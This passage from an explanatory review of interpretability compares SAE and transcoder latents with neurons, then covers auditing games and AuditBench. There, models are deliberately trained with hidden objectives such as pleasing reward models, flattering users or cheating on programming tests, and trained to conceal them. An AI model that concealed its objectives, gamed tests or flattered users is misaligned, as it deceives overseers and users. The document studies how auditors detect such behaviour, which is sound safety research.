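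A latent can also be more specific than the neurons it resembles. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-looking words such as "ted". A transcoder latent that fires only on "red" has a decoder direction close to a weighted sum of these three neurons and a fourth. The similarity is 0.78, compared with 0.58 for the nearest neuron alone.

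Loose matches can also affect the model's behaviour. Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons. In a public transcoder for the same layer, 63 latents closely matched these neurons and 24 matched them only loosely. Removing the 63 lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%, while removing the 24 alone had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the 24 artifacts of training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, so the 24 seem to matter once the 63 are gone.

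### Keeping only the strongest neurons

If a matched latent is roughly a neuron with its weak activations removed, researchers can remove the weak activations from the neurons directly. Ye and colleagues did this by keeping only the ten strongest neurons on each token. This raised the automated readability score for Gemma 2 2B from 0.71 to 0.77, compared with 0.78 for SAE latents and 0.79 for transcoder latents. Neurons in a model with random weights scored 0.68, so all these scores fall within a narrow range.

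The thresholded neurons also had almost no absorption, but neurons in the random model scored nearly as well on that test. Low absorption is therefore not evidence that neurons represent whole concepts.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested readability by showing a language model texts that activate two different units and asking which unit another text belongs to. Neurons did about as well as latents on texts from the top of their activation range, but worse on texts from the whole range. So much of the polysemanticity that earlier ratings found in neurons may be in their weaker activations.

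The team also replaced whole MLP layers with their strongest neurons, usually 32 to 128 per token. This changed the model's predictions a lot, so they trained a linear map for each layer to correct the output. The predictions were then closer to the original model's than with transcoders. The corrected neurons still reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders did, so the team conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on behaviour.

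This comparison favours neurons, because the correction was trained partly to preserve the model's predictions, whereas transcoders are normally trained only to reproduce the MLP's output. A fairer test would train the same correction for the transcoders. When the team traced computations instead, using 10 to 100 units per token, Gemma Scope transcoders accounted for more of the path from input to output than an equal number of neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

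### A language model with known units

A feature that matches a neuron is a good sign only if neurons are the right units. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model in which neurons are the right units, at least for the MLP layers. The model has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and was trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 hidden units, but only the eight most active keep their values on any token. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known vectors, which is the kind of structure an SAE is meant to find.

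The neurons are also interpretable. One responds to loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story. GPT-4o-mini described 100 of the neurons and used the descriptions to predict which texts activate them, with an accuracy of 0.866, where guessing scores 0.5. The same test gave 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 0.667 for an ordinary model with equally wide MLPs, so most of the gain comes from limiting the number of active neurons.

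The team then trained an SAE on the output of the third layer's MLP and a transcoder on the same MLP, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. For each neuron, they found the learned decoder direction closest to its output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder, 52.6% higher than the SAE's 0.465. By comparison, the closest of 8,192 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.24.

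The SAE did poorly under nearly ideal conditions, with the right number of latents and the right sparsity. The transcoder still did better when Korznikov and colleagues changed the sparsity or used BatchTopK or Matryoshka designs. They think this is because an SAE can use any set of directions that reconstructs the output, whereas a transcoder must also predict the output from the input. Even so, the transcoder's average of 0.709 means it recovered many neurons only approximately.

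The same model shows how polysemantic neurons can arise. The team trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 hidden units to imitate the sparse MLP. Each neuron in the ordinary MLP drew most of its activity from about 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons. One neuron combined those for body parts after "own", verbs after "they", expressions of time after "upon" and certain words after "together".

This complicates the case for studying neurons in ordinary models. If their MLPs are similarly compressed, a latent that matches a neuron also reproduces that neuron's mixture of original units, and a latent that matches no neuron could be closer to those units. Researchers could test this by training a transcoder on the compressed MLP and checking whether its latents match the 1,024 mixed neurons or the 8,192 original ones.

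### Models with few connections

Another way to make neurons readable is to limit their connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A neuron with few input and output connections is less able to take part in many unrelated computations.

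On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The full circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

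*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that many of the remaining weights can be interpreted one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

These models do not remove the need for other methods. Some of their neurons are still polysemantic, especially in harder tasks, and Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. So the team also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark and mapped the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other kind of mark. The map into the sparse model works much like an SAE encoder, but its latents are the activations of a working model.

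### From transcoders to SAEs

How far these results apply to SAEs depends on which activations the SAE is trained on. An SAE trained on MLP hidden activations could in principle copy neurons directly, since each neuron is one coordinate of its input. An SAE trained on MLP outputs doesn't receive the hidden activations, but each neuron still adds to the output along a fixed direction that a latent can match.

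Shabalin and Piotrowski tested the second case with two TopK SAEs on the MLP outputs of one layer in Gemma 3 4B. At a looser threshold of 0.5, 4.4% of latents matched a neuron's output vector, and these produced 19.2% of the activity. With a new seed, 83% of the matching latents recurred, compared with 1.2% of the others. Matching latents were therefore more stable, as in TopK transcoders, but they seem to produce a smaller share of the activity than in transcoders.

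The residual stream combines the outputs of many layers, so it has no single layer of neurons for a latent to copy. A latent there could match the output vector of a neuron in some earlier layer, but it could also combine neurons from several layers or represent information that attention has moved. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet take the residual stream as input, as do many of the SAEs used in tests of absorption and city facts. The shares measured in transcoders therefore do not show how many of these SAEs' latents are copies of neurons.

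## Finding what nobody thought to look for

A researcher must name a concept before training a probe for it, so probes are of little help when nobody knows what to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are most useful in this situation. In the tests where SAEs lost to simpler methods, the question named the concept, as in "Does this text mention dogs?" The tasks where they did well required finding the concept, as in "What makes people click on a headline?" Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher cannot specify it in advance, even if it is familiar. Everyone understands surprise, for example, but a researcher may not know that it predicts clicks.

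### Searching for what makes headlines popular

Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses from a collection of texts, such as headlines with a record of how many clicks each one got:

1. Convert each headline into an embedding, a vector that represents the whole text, and train an SAE on the embeddings.
2. Select the latents that predict clicks.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent from the headlines that activate it. If the description is "protests", the hypothesis is that headlines about protests get more clicks.
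4. Label the headlines for the concept directly, and check that the labels predict clicks too.

The last step lets the method tolerate faulty latents. A latent that fires on only half of the protest headlines is a poor detector, but it can still suggest that protests matter, and the labels will then show their true effect.

The argument holds only if researchers have something to select latents by, such as clicks, and a way to check a lead without the latent. The latents must also be precise. Peng and colleagues cite the 2025 Anthropic study that traced how a model answers questions about state capitals. It also found that when the model writes a rhyming couplet about a hungry rabbit, a latent for "rabbit" is already active at the end of the first line, which suggests that the model plans its rhyme. A latent for animals in general would not have shown this. The dictionary must also contain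 a suitable latent, because checking leads removes false ones but cannot recover a concept that the search missed.

One test of the headline method selected coordinates of the embeddings instead of SAE latents. This produced fewer statistically significant hypotheses, and people rated them less helpful. The test directly compares latents with raw coordinates on a discovery task, but embedding coordinates are probably a weak baseline, like those of the residual stream. The SAE also did better than prompting a language model or counting phrases.

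The search uses labels, since someone has to record the clicks. A linear probe could use the same labels to predict clicks from the raw embeddings, perhaps more accurately than the latents do. But the probe would combine all the cues into one score. Latents keep the cues separate, as they did when researchers used latents to find flaws in datasets.

### What splitting costs a search

A made-up example shows how much the faults of latents matter here. Suppose 400 of 10,000 headlines are about protests and get 0.25 standard deviations more clicks than the rest. A researcher tests 1,000 units one at a time, comparing the headlines that activate each unit with the others. With so many tests, a difference has to be about 4.1 standard errors from zero to be convincing.

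| Unit | Headlines on which it fires | Difference in clicks | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent for all protests | 400 | 0.25 | 4.9 |
| Latent that misses a fifth of protests | 320 | 0.25 | 4.4 |
| One of four latents for kinds of protest | 100 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| Neuron for protests and three unrelated topics, all equally common | 1,600 | 0.06 | 2.3 |

Absorption does little harm here because the latent with gaps still passes. Splitting does much more harm, since none of the four narrow latents passes, and about 16 in 1,000 irrelevant units would score as well as each of them by chance. The polysemantic neuron gives an equally weak signal. In general, splitting a rare concept into *k* equal parts divides the score by about √*k*, and so does mixing it with *k* − 1 equally common topics.

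"Protests by clergy" accurately describes a narrow latent, and it quickly suggests testing protests in general. A complete description of the neuron would list four topics, and the researcher would have to test each one. A composed latent, such as one for protests in Mexico, is also a usable lead, but it may suggest a hypothesis that is too narrow.

One remedy for splitting is to group related latents before looking for patterns. *Data-centric interp on RL environments* (2026) combines latents into hypotheses about how language models' behaviour changes as they learn to play Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate. This method found fine-grained changes such as role-playing and switching languages. A language model that summarised the games found strategic behaviour and bugs in the game environment, so the two methods were complementary.

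### The 2025 auditing game

Someone checking a model for hidden problems may have no number to predict, unlike someone studying headlines. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and other groups try to find it. Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in 2025 with four human teams.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its hidden objective was to please reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Anthropic first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Anthropic then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. An auditor therefore had to find the common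 cause of many odd habits, not just a single habit such as adding chocolate.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. SAEs were one of several techniques in the game, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes the discovery to teams inspecting active latents. But the SAE in the game's interpretability audit had an advantage, because its training data included the documents about the Oxford study.

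*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to get evidence that also worked without latents. One makes the model write the user's next message, and 1.2% of the samples revealed information about the biases. The other asks it to complete a text about why "the assistant" behaves strangely, and 11.4% of those samples did. The model had learned to conceal its objective when speaking as an assistant, but these methods have it write as someone else.

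Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, also from 2025, Anthropic therefore gave the task to AI agents, which can start each run without that knowledge. A single agent succeeded in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. In one run, an agent used interpretability tools to guess that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning.

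### An SAE that had not seen the documents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that the agents could win with an SAE trained on the model's own data but failed with one whose training data lacked the Oxford documents. They worry that an SAE may mainly be a complicated way to search for incriminating training data, so in a new version of the game they trained one on general text alone. Agents with this SAE found latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but no latent for reward-model bias itself. The SAE did not reliably raise the agents' success rate, whether or not they could also search the training data.

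The alternative was a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which uses text in place of an SAE's latents. One language model turns an activation vector into a short description, and a second tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Like an SAE, an NLA needs no labelled concepts, but it has no fixed dictionary whose entries could split or go missing.

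Agents with an NLA could find the hidden objective without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to show one of its habits and read the NLA's descriptions of the activations, some of which mentioned known biases of reward models. The comparison with the SAE was somewhat uneven because the NLA's two language models started as copies of the model under investigation, so they had already learned from the Oxford documents, while the SAE had not.

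NLA descriptions also often get the theme right but invent details, so researchers have to look for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens and confirm them in other ways. NLAs have still led to a discovery outside a game. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the team to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

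The new version of the game also shows why an auditor can't use an SAE to rule out a concept. The model had learned about reward-model bias, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned it, but the SAE had no clear latent for it. Even an SAE with the right latent could mislead an auditor, because latents for chocolate and other habits could absorb it and stop it from activating in the cases that matter.

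Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues got better results from a general SAE when they recreated the hidden objective in Llama 3.3 70B. They examined the 20 latents most active at the start of the model's answers. One fired wherever the model acted on a bias, whether by recommending films, encouraging people to vote or adding needless decimal places. It also fired on mentions of the Oxford study. The latent provided new evidence, because the two methods that make the model write as someone else had failed on this version.

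This latent is polysemantic. In the original Llama model, it fires mostly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and also on text about machine learning. An auditor who relied on a description written for the original model might well have overlooked it. The researchers already knew which biases to look for, and say they are unsure whether the latent would have helped a team that didn't.

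### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

The auditing game involved one hidden objective, whereas *AuditBench* covers 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. It has 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of these behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained half of the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per run.

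The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second language model to write many varied text openings, which the model under investigation then continued. SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model, even though the team had filtered incoherent results out of the SAE output.

SAEs did help with one behaviour, a bias against regulating AI. In models trained on documents and given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 with an SAE. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about policy. But the best methods that only sample text found the bias in 15 of 16 runs, and an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations,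 found it in 14.

The agents sometimes missed a behavior even when the SAE gave them a relevant latent. Some models cheat on programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE had latents for the format of such problems, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A better agent might get more from the same latents, so these results measure the SAE and the agent together.

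Results also depend on how researchers train the models. *The Model Organism Lottery* tests SAEs on versions of Gemma 3 1B that each have one of two harmless quirks, a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. On 50 prompts unrelated to either quirk, Szablewski and colleagues found the latents whose activations had risen most compared with the original model. A language model given the quirk then judged which of the latents' descriptions were relevant to it.

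Some descriptions will seem relevant by chance, so they estimated a noise floor by judging the descriptions from each group of models for relevance to the other group's quirk. Only one of 12 models exceeded the noise floor, with 6.2% of its latents judged relevant compared with 5.7%. Even among 150 latents, the most they ranked, this is a difference of less than one latent. The noise floor is also imprecise because they estimated it from seven control scores.

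All five submarine models exceeded the threshold when the prompts were about military topics but did not mention submarines. For Italian food, only one model did, and on only one of two measures. Latents can therefore help an auditor who already suspects the right topic, but this falls short of finding something nobody thought to look for. The study used one small SAE with public descriptions, so a larger dictionary might do better.

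### Searching without an SAE

The closest alternative would be to search through automatically described neurons. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that much early work on automatic descriptions concerned neurons, but say that descriptions fit latents much better. This advantage may be smaller than they suggest, since keeping only the strongest neurons on each token nearly closed the gap in readability scores in Gemma 2 2B. Neurons can also support discovery. The Goodfire researchers found the group of neurons that handles "an" without choosing that task in advance. But neither *AuditBench* nor *The Model Organism Lottery* gave auditors neurons with descriptions. The test with headlines used embedding coordinates, so it provides little evidence about hidden MLP neurons.

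Auditors who have both the suspect model and the original can subtract one model's activations from the other's. Szablewski and colleagues gave these differences to activation oracles, again using prompts unrelated to the quirks. A language model that had not been told the quirk then tried to name it from the oracles' descriptions. It was right 41.1% of the time on average for models the researchers had trained directly, but only 16.3% for models trained to imitate those models' answers. These figures can't be compared directly with the SAE results, which measure the share of relevant latents. But the SAE test should have been easier, because its judge knew what to look for.

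Researchers may also be able to find differences between models from their answers alone. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, a language model listed the differences in each pair and grouped similar ones. In the other, a separate model with an SAE read the answers, and the researchers looked for latents that fired more often on one model's text.

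The two methods were about equally good at predicting differences on new prompts, but the SAE's hypotheses were narrower. For two versions of Gemini, the language model reported that one used more tables, while the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. For a model trained to give risky financial advice, the SAE method reported more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions. That hypothesis oddly mixes grammar with content, but it is still a lead. Only the language model reported that the financial model's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. Neither method detected another model's assumption that its users are women, because that assumption almost never affected the answers. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals could have revealed it.

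An auditor wants to find a model's unexpected behaviours and learn what causes them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, had a language model read ordinary answers and flag unexpected behaviour. An agent then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, a model made a coding mistake because a function's parameters had misleading names. This process found thousands of behaviours without any interpretability tool.

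They then used the results to test how well an SAE, an NLA and an activation oracle helped another agent predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The agent did no better with any of these tools than it did by reading the conversation alone. The tools usually described the behaviour and its suspected cause, which the agent could already see in the text, but almost never indicated whether one led to the other. The agent was given a hypothesis to judge, so this does not test whether latents can suggest new ones. It does show that a relevant latent is weak evidence about causes until someone changes the prompt or the activations and observes the result.
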